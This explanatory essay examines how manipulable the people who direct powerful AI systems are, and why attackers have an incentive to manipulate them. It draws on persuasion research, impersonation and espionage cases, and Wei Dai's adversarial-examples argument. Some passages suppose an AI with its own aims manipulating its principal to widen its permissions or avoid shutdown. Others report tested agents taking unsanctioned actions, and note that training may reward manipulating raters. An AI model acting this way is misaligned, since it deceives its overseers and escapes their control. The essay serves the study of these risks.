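# How vulnerable people are to manipulation, and the incentive to manipulate those who direct powerful AI

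## What counts as manipulation, and who directs an AI system

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Philosophers have mostly studied it in medical consent, advertising and politics. AI raises the stakes because a system that can move money, direct weapons or carry out government policy acts for the people who instruct it, so anyone who can manipulate those people can steer the system. Researchers disagree about how easily those people could be manipulated, and about whether AI could also protect them.

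Suppose a finance ministry official directs an AI system with authority over a national reserve fund. On the official's instruction, the system can lend several billion euros within minutes. A mid-sized bank is close to failing, and the official must decide by Friday whether to lend to it. About two hundred items arrive during the week: staff briefings, a letter from the bank's chair, calls from colleagues in other ministries, a study by a research institute, emails from strangers, and the AI system's own morning summaries. Most of the senders are doing their ordinary jobs, but a few want a particular decision and do not much care how they get it, and the official cannot tell by looking which senders those are.

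An AI system is powerful if its actions can shift large amounts of money, military force or political power, as the ministry's system can. Its principals are the people whose instructions it acts on, in this case the official and perhaps a minister higher up. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic itself, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. Other people can take part in a conversation without being principals. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that the email contains them but keep acting on the user's instructions. By the same rule, if the bank's chair sends a letter demanding the money, the ministry's system should treat the letter only as information about what the chair wants. To get money from the reserve fund,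 the chair would have to either trick the system into breaking this rule or get the official to order the payment.

### Fair and unfair persuasion

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sets out a scheme that several later papers use. Its broadest category is influence, which includes coercion and persuasion. Unlike coercion, persuasion is something a person can, at least in theory, resist. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative, and deception is a special case of manipulation. Social engineering, a term from computer security, is not part of the scheme but overlaps with deception.

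| Term | Meaning | In the official's week |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Any attempt to change beliefs, wishes or actions by communication, fair or unfair | Every letter that argues for or against the loan |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by honest reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject | A staff economist sends the bank's accounts and a calculation of the likely losses |
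| Manipulation | Persuasion that works by deceiving people or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement | A colleague knows that the official feels guilty about an earlier bank failure, and mentions it in every call |
| Deception | Manipulation that plants a false belief | The bank sends forged accounts |
| Coercion | Influence that leaves a person no acceptable alternative | A caller threatens the official's family |
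| Social engineering | Getting access, money or secrets by deceiving a person instead of breaking a machine | A caller poses as the ministry's IT desk and asks for a login code |

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation in text that is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The text is rationally persuasive if it does so through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that experts from more than thirty countries advised on, puts more emphasis on awareness. It defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness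 or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest arguments so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs.

The two definitions agree about forged accounts. They differ on the colleague's guilt-inducing reminders, because the official may see what the colleague is doing and still give in. El-Sayed and colleagues would count that as manipulation, but whether it qualifies under the awareness test is doubtful.

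Neither definition depends on what a machine intends. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe the disagreement over whether large language models, the text-producing programs behind today's AI assistants, can have beliefs or intentions. They avoid this dispute by looking at behaviour, and use the term strategic deception when a system can produce true output but selectively produces false output where rewards or instructions favour it. A system that simply gets a fact wrong may mislead the official just as badly, but it needs a different remedy.

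### Where manipulation begins

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most philosophers' accounts of manipulation into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. In its most influential form, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice. This excludes nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are easy to notice. The second family treats manipulation as trickery that puts someone in a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a misplaced fear or excessive guilt. It also has trouble with nagging, since the person who gives in may believe and feel nothing faulty. The third family counts any pressure short of coercion as manipulation, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing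 a drug will cause displeasure. Pressure accounts handle nagging well, but most of their defenders grant that some manipulation involves no pressure.

Robert Noggle proposed in 2025 that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, because someone who yields to pressure acts against their own better judgement. Shlomo Cohen argued the same year that manipulation has no sharp boundary, and that acts can only resemble the clear cases more or less closely. Cass Sunstein, who wants a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

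The official faces this problem even in ordinary documents. The staff economist has to write either that nine in ten banks in this position repay or that one in ten defaults, and the choice may affect the official's decision. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to accept an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of deliberate framing point out that the writer has to choose some wording. The encyclopedia compares this to a packed subway train, where passengers cannot avoid bumping into one another but are still not entitled to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

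It is even harder to judge whether silence is manipulative. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes a persuader who argues honestly for a claim they sincerely believe, but deliberately withholds a true fact because the listener would take it as evidence against the claim. Breakey calls this rational manipulation if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Suppose a memo arguing for the loan leaves out the bank's losses abroad. This would not count as rational manipulation if the memo came from the bank's lobbyist, because the official should expect the omission, but it would if the same memo came from the official's own adviser. A reader, human or machine, who sees only the text therefore can't judge whether it is manipulative.

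*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) offers a more practical test, which compares the stated intent with a hidden one. Under this test, manipulation involves an undisclosed objective that the person has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. The test counts the research institute's study as manipulation if the bank secretly paid for it, but misses the colleague on the telephone, who says openly that they want the loan. Many messages also mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client about their body, and they concede that the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice".

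Another disagreement is about harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm, which lies in subverting someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which depends on what the person then does. If a trick leads an official to lend to a bank and the bank repays the loan, only the process was harmful. The paper notes that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidance also leaves room for "lawful persuasion", which, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), stays within the bounds of transparency and respect for individual autonomy. This kind of legal test is more useful to a regulator reviewing a case afterwards than to someone deciding whether to believe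 an email.

Any defence against manipulation has to act on this distinction. A protective assistant is an AI system that works for one person and warns of, filters or answers attempts to manipulate that person. Suppose the official has one, and an email arrives predicting that depositors will be queuing in the street by Thursday. The email appeals to fear and urges haste, but it may also be the most important true thing anyone writes to the official all week. An assistant that blocks everything emotional or one-sided will block this email, while one that blocks only provable falsehoods will let through the reminders meant to make the official feel guilty and the memo that leaves out the losses.

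Honest messages are far more common than manipulative ones, which makes this problem worse. Suppose a thousand items reach the official in a month and ten are manipulative. An assistant that catches nine of the ten, and wrongly stops one honest item in twenty, will block nine manipulative items and about fifty honest ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the same trade-off in regulation, where measures that limit manipulation will probably also curtail useful educational, emotional and commercial applications of AI. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

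### What a manipulator can aim at, and from where

Someone who wants the loan approved can try to change what the official believes, for instance about the bank's chances of survival. Without disputing the facts, they can also try to change what the official values, so that saving jobs in one region seems more important than protecting the fund. Or they can try to change whom the official trusts. The encyclopedia's list of everyday manipulative tactics includes making a person doubt their own judgement so that they will rely on the manipulator's advice. Trust is probably the most useful of the three for a manipulator to change. A false belief about one bank affects one loan, and the official may correct it after seeing the next set of accounts, but an official who has learned to distrust the staff economist and call the friendly colleague instead will read every later document differently.

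The attempts can come from other people, from AI systems that other people use, or from the principal's own AI. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of AI persuasion includes text that a person has an AI write and then sends unaltered. An email from the bank's chair may therefore belong to either of the first two groups, and the official often can't tell which.

The official's own AI system is a special case because it writes the morning summaries, which determine what the official sees of everything else. El-Sayed and colleagues give reasons to worry about AI systems in this position: they can adjust to a person's replies in real time, they can shift someone's views over long periods in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what they write. A system could learn to manipulate without anyone planning it. Developers commonly train models to produce answers that people rate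 highly, and Bengio and colleagues warn that this may reward a model for manipulating the raters. Outsiders can also influence the system. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists attackers who plant instructions in the material that an AI system reads (prompt injection), as well as advertisers, platform operators and developers, who shape a system through its default settings or their commercial terms without attacking it.

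### How researchers measure persuasion

In the usual experiment, researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them a message or let them talk with an AI system, and then ask again. They often report the change in percentage points (a rise from 21% to 40% is 19 percentage points). If average agreement on a 100-point scale rises by ten, everyone may have moved ten points, or one person in five may have moved fifty while the rest did not move. A ten-point shift could settle the decision of an official who is nearly undecided about the loan, but it would not change the decision of one who is firmly against it.

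People also change their answers for reasons unrelated to the message, so a good experiment includes a control group. What the experiment measures depends on what that group does. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Their control group read information cards that favoured one side, while the other participants discussed the topic with an AI model that argued for one side. The comparison therefore shows what the conversation adds to one-sided reading. An experiment whose control group reads nothing relevant would measure something different, so its results would not be directly comparable with theirs.

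They report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose 20% of the control group sign a petition, compared with 33% of the people who talked with the AI. The odds of signing are 20 to 80 in the control group and 33 to 67 in the AI group, so the odds ratio is about 2, although the share of signers rose by 13 percentage points and did not double. An increase from 1% to 2% also gives an odds ratio of about 2.

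Stated belief is a weak guide to action, and Akbulut and colleagues measured both. In their public policy studies, participants first rated their belief on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers then asked whether they would sign a petition and whether they would donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group, which participants learned at the end was fictitious. The AI affected beliefs and signatures but had no detectable effect on donations. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure persuasive rather than manipulative efficacy because it doesn't distinguish between people influenced by fair means and people influenced by unfair ones. To identify the means, they had another AI model search the conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency.

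Ethics boards would not let researchers trick a minister out of a reserve fund, so the stakes in such studies stay low. A more fundamental limit is that experiments report averages over many people, whereas the person who wants the loan needs one decision from one official and can keep trying. In computer science, an adversarial example is an input, found by search, that makes a usually reliable system judge badly. Researchers can learn little from an average effect, whatever its size, about whether such inputs exist for a particular person.

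### Where the views part

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that human judgement will fail under enough pressure. Others think people are much harder to manipulate, though it is an open question whether their ordinary wariness would hold up against a machine that can try thousands of approaches. Those who would give the official a protective assistant have to show that it can recognise manipulation often enough to justify its false alarms, and that it would not manipulate the official itself from a better position. Others would rely as little as possible on anyone's judgement and use procedural safeguards, such as requiring a second signature or a waiting period before the money moves. However, a manipulator might be able to persuade the second signatory too.

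## Why the people who direct a powerful AI are worth manipulating

Wei Dai argued in 2018 that in a world with many AI systems, some serving different owners and some serving nobody, each owner would have a strong incentive to use their AI to shift other people's values to the owner's benefit. Dai argued that owners would have this incentive even if other people lost more than the owner gained.

That last condition separates manipulation from trade. Suppose the loan in the ministry example is worth €50 million to the failing bank and would cost the reserve fund €200 million on average. The bank could not buy the loan openly, because it would have to offer at least €200 million, four times what the loan is worth to it. If the bank's chair can trick the official instead, nobody has to agree to a price, and the chair can ignore the fund's loss.

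When several parties can manipulate one another, all of them may end up worse off. Imagine two companies, each headed by one person who directs a powerful AI system. If one company manipulates the other's head, it gains 10 and the other loses 30. Manipulating adds 10 to a company's own result whatever the other company does, so a company that considers only its own result will do it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both manipulate, each ends at −20 instead of the zero they would have had if both had held back. What they spend on defending themselves would add to that loss.

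Wei Dai wrote about values, but an attacker who needs only one decision from someone can get it without changing that person's values, by exploiting a false belief or misplaced trust. The incentive to manipulate is easiest to work out in this simpler case.

### The attacker's sum

Whether an attempt is worth making depends on p, the chance that it succeeds, on V, the value of the changed decision to the attacker, and on c, the cost of the attempt:

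expected gain = p × V − c

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of swaying a decision worth $1 billion to them, and the attempt costs $100,000. One percent of $1 billion is $10 million, so the expected gain after the cost is $9.9 million. An attacker who can afford only one attempt still has a 99% chance of losing the $100,000. A government or a large criminal group can approach hundreds of people, so the expected gain is a better guide for them.

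The value of p is the least certain of the three numbers, because nobody has measured it for ministers or company heads. The attacker breaks even when p equals c divided by V, which here is one in ten thousand. Even if leaders are hard to manipulate, an attempt with these stakes and at this cost is therefore worthwhile for the attacker unless p is below one in ten thousand.

V grows with the power of the AI system. The same trick might work on an official who can only write recommendations and on one whose instruction releases billions, but the bank gains far more from manipulating the second. A powerful system may also remove people who used to stand between an order and its effect. Clerks and lawyers who have to carry out a payment may find it odd and ask about it. A system that lends within minutes of the official's instruction leaves much less time for anyone to ask.

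V also grows as control passes into fewer hands, even if the total amount of power stays the same. Suppose a thousand loan officers each control $1 million. At one chance in a hundred, tricking one of them is worth $10,000 on average, so an attempt that costs $100,000 loses $90,000. Now give the whole $1 billion to one person. The same attempt, with the same chance of success, has an expected gain of $9.9 million. (Requiring several people to approve each payment would change this sum again.)

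Some decisions of great commercial value already depend on one person. Semafor reports that members of President Trump's own party criticized his decision to let the AI chip company Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China. The decision mattered to Nvidia's income and to two governments' military plans, so many people had a reason to influence it, honestly or not.

AI lowers c mainly by replacing human time. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the period of OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, points out that friends and partners probably influence people far more than advertisements do, but that personal conversation takes hours of somebody's time. An AI system can hold such conversations with many people at once. The essay estimates that a developer could gather training data for a persuasive system by paying human participants $20 an hour to talk. At that rate, $100 million would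 buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations, at a little over $3 each, and the trained system could then be used on any number of targets. The essay guesses that the money would come from the advertising industry, which spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year, from propagandists, who spend tens of billions, and from ideological groups.

Attackers may not need an expensive model either. Results from nearly 77,000 British participants indicate that even very small, widely available models can be persuasive on political issues (University of Oxford, 2025). Average effects on the public are weak evidence of how ministers would respond, but the finding suggests that the price of a model will not stop many attackers.

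When manipulation costs less, more people are worth approaching. If an attempt costs $100,000 and has a one in a hundred chance of success, it pays only if the decision is worth more than $10 million to the attacker. If the cost falls to $1,000, that threshold falls to $100,000. The attacker can then also afford to work on an official's deputy, secretary and relatives, any of whom might later persuade the official without knowing they were part of a plan.

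### Who would try, and for what

A rival state might want an official to empty a reserve fund shortly before a crisis, or a general to hold back an AI-directed defence for an hour. It might also want a slower, less dramatic change, such as a lasting preference for one supplier or a habit of distrusting one ally. States have money and patience, and many already run intelligence services whose work includes winning people over.

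Competitors have narrower aims. The head of an AI company decides when to release a model, whom to supply and which research to fund, so a rival could gain by manipulating them into a delay or an expensive mistake. Anthropic warns in its filing with the US securities regulator that competitors, as well as state-backed actors, could put pressure on its staff, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

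Staff and political factions can probably manipulate the principal with the least effort and the best chance of success. They already have that person's attention, and they know what the principal fears and whom the principal admires. A deputy may want a promotion, and one wing of a governing party may want a policy that the other wing opposes. Such people can often get what they want without lying, by choosing which facts reach the principal and in what order.

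Sellers and lobbyists want contracts, licences and favourable rules, and much of what they do to get them is lawful and may be honest. In December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump and then Republican senators behind closed doors, while technology executives were seeking policies that included limited chip sales to China (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). Nothing in that account suggests manipulation. But dishonest lobbyists have as much reason as honest ones to try to influence such a decision, and the person who makes it will hear from both.

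Criminals mostly want money, and they already have practice manipulating people for it. US prosecutors have accused three people of stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026).

The remaining attacker is an AI system with aims of its own. It might aim to get its principal to widen its permissions, ignore a warning about it or leave it running, so V need not involve money. Manipulation would take it almost no effort if the principal already reads its summaries every morning. An assigned task can be reason enough to influence whoever stands in the way, even if the system has no grand or lasting ambitions. In 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that agents being tested had taken unsanctioned action directed at real people while working on an assigned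 task.

### Manipulating the principal or attacking the system

An attacker who wants the ministry's money has several other ways to go after it.

| Method | What the attacker gets | Main obstacle | What the ministry might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a copy of the AI model | A system to run elsewhere, without authority over the fund | Computer and building security | A large transfer of data |
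| Break into the official's account | The power to give orders until someone stops it | Passwords, login codes and monitoring | Orders that the official never gave |
| Plant instructions in a document the system reads | One or more wrong actions by the system | The system's rule that only principals give orders | Actions that nobody ordered |
| Manipulate the official | A genuine order | The official's judgement | Possibly nothing |

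An order that an official has been manipulated into giving passes every check on who sent it, because the official logs in with the right code, from the right machine, and means what they type. An AI system that faithfully serves the official will then carry out the order, so its loyalty helps the attacker. The AI may question an order that looks foolish or harmful, but lending to a struggling bank is a normal thing for the official to order. Investigators will later find a decision that looks like a mistake or a change of mind, which is far harder to treat as an attack than a stolen password.

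If engineers make AI systems harder to steal, break into or trick, the people who direct those systems will be as easy to manipulate as before. Some attackers will give up, and others will try to manipulate those people instead.

Manipulation has drawbacks for the attacker, though. A thief who copies a model can use it for years, whereas a manipulated official may reconsider next week, fall ill or lose the job. Manipulation also works only if the attacker wants something that the official might plausibly decide. Flattery is unlikely to make a finance official send the reserve fund to an unknown account, but someone who has broken into the official's login can try it. So theft suits an attacker who wants the technology, a break-in suits one who wants something blatant and quick, and manipulation suits one who wants an outcome that the principal could defend in public.

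Attackers can combine hacking with manipulation. An attacker who steals an official's diary can learn when the official is tired and whom they trust. Attackers also often use social engineering to get a password, which they then use to break into a computer. Most documented cases involve one of these combinations, and few involve a direct attempt to change a policy decision.

### Documented attempts on officials and AI companies

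Impersonation is the most clearly documented tactic. The FBI's public alert *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traces the activity back to at least 2023. Impostors send the target a text or an AI-generated voice message that claims to come from a Cabinet-level official, a member of Congress or someone at the White House. Almost immediately, they ask to move to an encrypted messaging app. There they discuss a subject the target knows well, such as trade and security negotiations, offer a meeting with the president, or mention a possible seat on a company's board.

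The requests come later. Some impostors ask for a money transfer or a copy of a passport. Others ask for a code that gives them the target's contact list, or for an introduction to someone the target knows, either of which makes the next approach more convincing. According to an earlier FBI alert, many targets of messages sent since April 2025 were current or former senior officials.

In June 2025 someone used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to approach three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to a diplomatic cable described in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The cable said the likely aim was to gain access to information or accounts. Goldman (2025) reported no public evidence that the approach had worked. The case shows that attackers can easily get a message in front of very senior people.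 It is much weaker evidence that such messages can change what a government does, since that was probably not the aim.

The most prominent case of 2026 involves Nvidia's Huang, who acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre firm. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) summarises reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited the executive, and that surveillance showed the executive passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. On December 3, senators from both parties questioned Huang about the national security implications (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang told them that officials had never warned of possible ties to Chinese intelligence (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised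 Chinese spying concerns*, 2026).

Huang resigned over the affair, and Nvidia's board later reinstated him at Trump's urging. *US senators grill Nvidia CEO over affair with alleged Chinese spy* (2026) adds that the administration assured board members that Huang had not compromised national security. The allegation, as reported, is about information reaching Beijing, not about anyone steering Huang's decisions. If it is true, an intelligence service invested in a close relationship with someone who runs a critical company and has access to the president. Such a relationship could be used for influence as well as spying.

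In another disputed case, the Justice Department has charged an OpenAI engineer with planting an audio recorder in the company's executive conference room. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised by Kanchwala (2026) in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, staff found the recorder on September 30, 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The Justice Department says the room regularly hosts talks about research, product plans and dealings with governments.

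Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with the engineer and was recruiting him for a Saudi AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED. The messages it quotes are about a job, and offering someone a job is legal. The engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*), and the engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted. If the charge is true, whoever collected the recordings would have learned what OpenAI's leaders worry about and disagree over, which would help a manipulator as well as a competitor.

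Some approaches begin before a person has any access. Anthropic says in a filing quoted by Constantin that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, says that an approach to an executive rarely opens with a request for secrets and may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast and requests to meet influential colleagues. The FBI similarly describes impostors who ask for introductions. By the time a security officer objects, O'Neill says, the executive may already be too emotionally invested to listen.

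AI companies' spending suggests that they take the threat seriously. According to figures Ma cites from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, while OpenAI's hiring rose from nine to 22 in a year. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. If that range applies to Anthropic's 33 hires, their salaries total roughly $7 million to $17 million a year. The companies also have trade secrets to protect, so only part of this spending is a response to manipulation.

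These cases are good evidence that attackers think powerful people are worth the trouble. But none of them gives a value for p, and together they are only weak evidence of how often attackers succeed. Investigators mostly learn of attempts that failed or went wrong, a minister who has been successfully manipulated may never find out, and nobody publishes a count of the attempts that targets ignored.

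### When the incentive disappears

The attacker's sum so far leaves out punishment. Let d be the chance that someone traces the attempt to the attacker, and L what the attacker would then lose:

expected gain = p × V − c − d × L

In the invented case, the attacker expected to gain $9.9 million. If the chance of being traced is one in ten, losing $99 million when traced would cancel that gain, but if the chance is one in a thousand, the loss would have to be $9.9 billion.

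Fear of discovery should therefore restrain attackers who can be identified and have something to lose. A large supplier caught deceiving a minister could lose contracts worth more than the decision it wanted. It can also argue its case honestly at almost no risk, and may prefer to even if that works less often. An employee is easy to trace and faces dismissal or prison. According to Kanchwala's report, the maximum sentence in the OpenAI case is five years.

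Anonymous attackers have much less to fear. The Nightly's *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign* reports that US authorities did not know who was behind the false Rubio messages. The FBI issued another alert in December 2025 because the impersonations had continued despite its earlier warning. A state can deny involvement, and its intelligence officers may be out of reach of any court. The colleague who plays on the official's guilt may have committed no punishable offence, even if everyone finds out. Deterrence works best against identifiable people who tell provable lies, and it gives other manipulators a reason to use subtler methods.

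Retaliation can restrain parties who expect to keep dealing with each other. In the example of the two companies, one that breaks a truce gains 10 in that round. If the other company then retaliates, both lose 20 in every later round, so the first of those rounds more than cancels the gain. Two states with comparable AI systems and vulnerable leaders might hold back for this reason, even without signing an agreement.

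The truce depends on each side being able to tell who broke it and having something the other could damage in return. A criminal gang has no reserve fund or minister to target. Wei Dai describes a further imbalance. People who are certain of what they want lose little by telling their AI to block any message that might change their values, but people who still hope to learn and to improve their values cannot shut out the world this way, so it is easier to retaliate against them than to protect them.

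In principle, bargaining should remove the incentive to manipulate wherever the victim would lose more than the manipulator would gain. If the loan would bring the bank €50 million and cost the fund €200 million, any payment between those amounts in return for leaving the official alone would leave both better off than successful manipulation. But the ministry could not check that the bank had kept the deal, since successful manipulation is hard to see, and a ministry known to pay would attract more people with the same threat. Ordinary bargaining over something the other side wants, such as chips or market access, does not have these problems, so a state that can get them by negotiation has less reason to manipulate the person who controls them.

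Wei Dai has suggested that AI systems might eventually solve the general problem by becoming very good at cooperating, perhaps by merging in a way that each side can verify, which would solve the problem of checking promises. But the terms of a merger would probably still depend on how much power each side had beforehand, and Wei Dai expects people with simple, fixed values to have the advantage in a contest of manipulation. A side that is better at manipulation could then get better terms without manipulating anyone, because the others would concede something to avoid the contest.

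## The view that human judgement fails under enough pressure

Nobody has measured how often an attempt to manipulate a minister or a company head would succeed. In 2018 Wei Dai gave a general reason to expect such attempts to succeed against almost anyone, if the attacker can search widely enough for the right approach. The argument starts from how machine-learned systems fail.

### From classifiers to people

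A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. It usually works well on new cases that resemble those examples, but it may fail when conditions change (engineers call this change distributional shift). It may also fail on adversarial examples, which can look ordinary to a person.

Good test results do not rule out such failures. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two high-dimensional spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on 10 million test points. But the boundary it learned was an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere), and most of its axes had the wrong length. Parts of the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network misclassified the points there.

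An example with invented numbers shows how 10 million random tests could miss this. Suppose the boundary lies 0.9 from the centre along half of the axes and 1.6 along the other half. In a space with many dimensions, a random point lies a little way along every axis, so the effects of the short and long axes roughly cancel out and the network classifies the point correctly. But a point on the inner sphere that lies exactly along a short axis is 1 from the centre, beyond the boundary at 0.9, so the network assigns it to the outer sphere. Random testing would almost never produce such a point, but someone who tried the axes one by one would find one within a few attempts.

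Wei Dai applies this to people, describing them as made up at least partly of modules like the ones in machine learning, which nobody designed with foresight. Human instincts took shape in a narrow range of conditions and may be poor guides outside it. In Wei Dai's example, a player discovers that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. The player's instincts may not settle whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first makes a difference if the player never means to resume it, or whether it would matter if identical creatures were living in other copies. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, since it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

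If human judgement works like this, an official's twenty years of good decisions show only that the official handles ordinary messages well. A deliberate search could still find messages that cause the official's judgement to fail. Wei Dai suggests that people have already found such failures without machines. Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may have exploited them, and many ineffective charities may be adversarial examples against the part of the brain that judges how much good a person is doing.

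*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) raised the possibility that even superintelligent systems will never be robust against adversarial inputs. It also argued that a well-meaning but exploitable AI need not be dangerous, especially if it can improve itself until it can no longer be exploited, which a human official can't do.

The search is harder with a person, though, because an attacker can send a network a million queries, while an official may grow suspicious and stop reading after a few odd emails. The attacker would have to practise on other people and hope that what works on them also works on the official.

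### Whether careful reasoning would notice

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, told Wei Dai that the analogy between people and AI models was weaker than it seemed. Shah expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar conditions. But people can reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge, which should help them notice when they face an adversarial example. Explicit reasoning has also worked in environments very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas AI models fail on inputs very close to their training examples.

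Wei Dai replied that explicit reasoning probably has adversarial examples too, in the form of arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. With enough time, and friendly people to discuss things with, reasoning might eventually get things right. But the official in the ministry has only until Friday, and in the short or medium run reasoning could still be wrong very often. Perhaps only a small fraction of people would ever reach the right judgement.

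Wei Dai grants that intuition and reasoning can check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. An official who can find no fault in an argument for lending at once, but feels uneasy about it, has a reason to stop. This check fails if both are wrong in the same direction, as may happen when the official badly wants the bank to survive, or if the official is so confident in one that they override the other. Wei Dai thinks the check often protects people from other people but would probably fail against a much stronger search. It is also unclear what people should do once they notice that they are confused about their own values.

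In a related discussion, the commenter cousin_it argued that reflection is dangerous and that instinct guards against it. For example, someone may develop a grand theory that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, even though they feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong. Wei Dai first objected that instincts can't be trusted in unfamiliar situations, but later concluded that reflection and instinct should check each other.

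Shah's objection is most convincing for decisions that can wait, because delay gives both checks time to work. A manipulator therefore has good reason to create urgency. The objection is less convincing when an argument is so long or technical that the official could not find the flaw even in a month.

### What the analogy adds

Paul Christiano, who was developing a method for making AI systems try to do what their users want, asked what the analogy added to the undisputed fact that some inputs make people behave badly. He also thought the remedies for people and for networks were quite different. For example, engineers can retrain a network on the inputs that fooled it, but nobody can raise an official again from childhood.

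Wei Dai answered that the analogy had changed an earlier assumption that people have something like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. Wei Dai now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a "small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, with a lot of bad behaviour all around it. The ministry can list its officials' known weaknesses and train them to be careful if the first view is right, but if the second is right, an attacker only has to push an official slightly beyond familiar situations, in almost any direction.

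Which view is right depends on how much searching it takes to find messages that make people act against their own aims. The analogy can't settle that, and neither side had measured it in 2018. Christiano already agreed that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. The two sides mainly disagreed about which problem most deserved work.

Another commenter asked what it could mean for values to be vulnerable. A classifier that labels a bus as a bird is wrong about the bus, but a person's values are the standard by which that person judges things, so it is hard to see what they could be wrong about unless there is an objective morality. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations. Anyone who persuaded the commenter to prefer one would probably have done it by changing the commenter's beliefs about the facts.

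Wei Dai had no formal answer, but accepted part of the point. Values seem to apply to people's mental models of the world, so in a sufficiently alien situation the model-building may break down before the values come into play. Wei Dai also thought that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain seems to deserve less weight than one they learned as a child, or one with a deep philosophical justification. A preference that comes from a random reaction to an alien situation is more like the value caused by the cosmic ray.

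This puzzle hardly matters for most manipulation of officials. An official who wants to protect the reserve fund but lends because of forged accounts has failed by their own standard. The puzzle does matter if years of persuasion have left the official sincerely wanting something else, because they would then see nothing to correct.

A different commenter argued that if people can never identify the situations in which their values misfire, the problem has no solution, and if they can, their complete values are immune after all. This ignores the harm done before people notice. Someone who realises after five years that an app was exploiting them has still lost those years, and an official may see through a trick only after paying out the money.

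### Arguments that are sincere and wrong

Judgement could fail in the same way without any attacker. Wei Dai also worried that a well-meaning AI could accidentally corrupt people's values, for example by designing more addictive games or producing moral arguments that are wrong but very convincing. The AI might accept those arguments itself, in which case it would be deceiving nobody, and an investigator looking for a hidden aim would find none.

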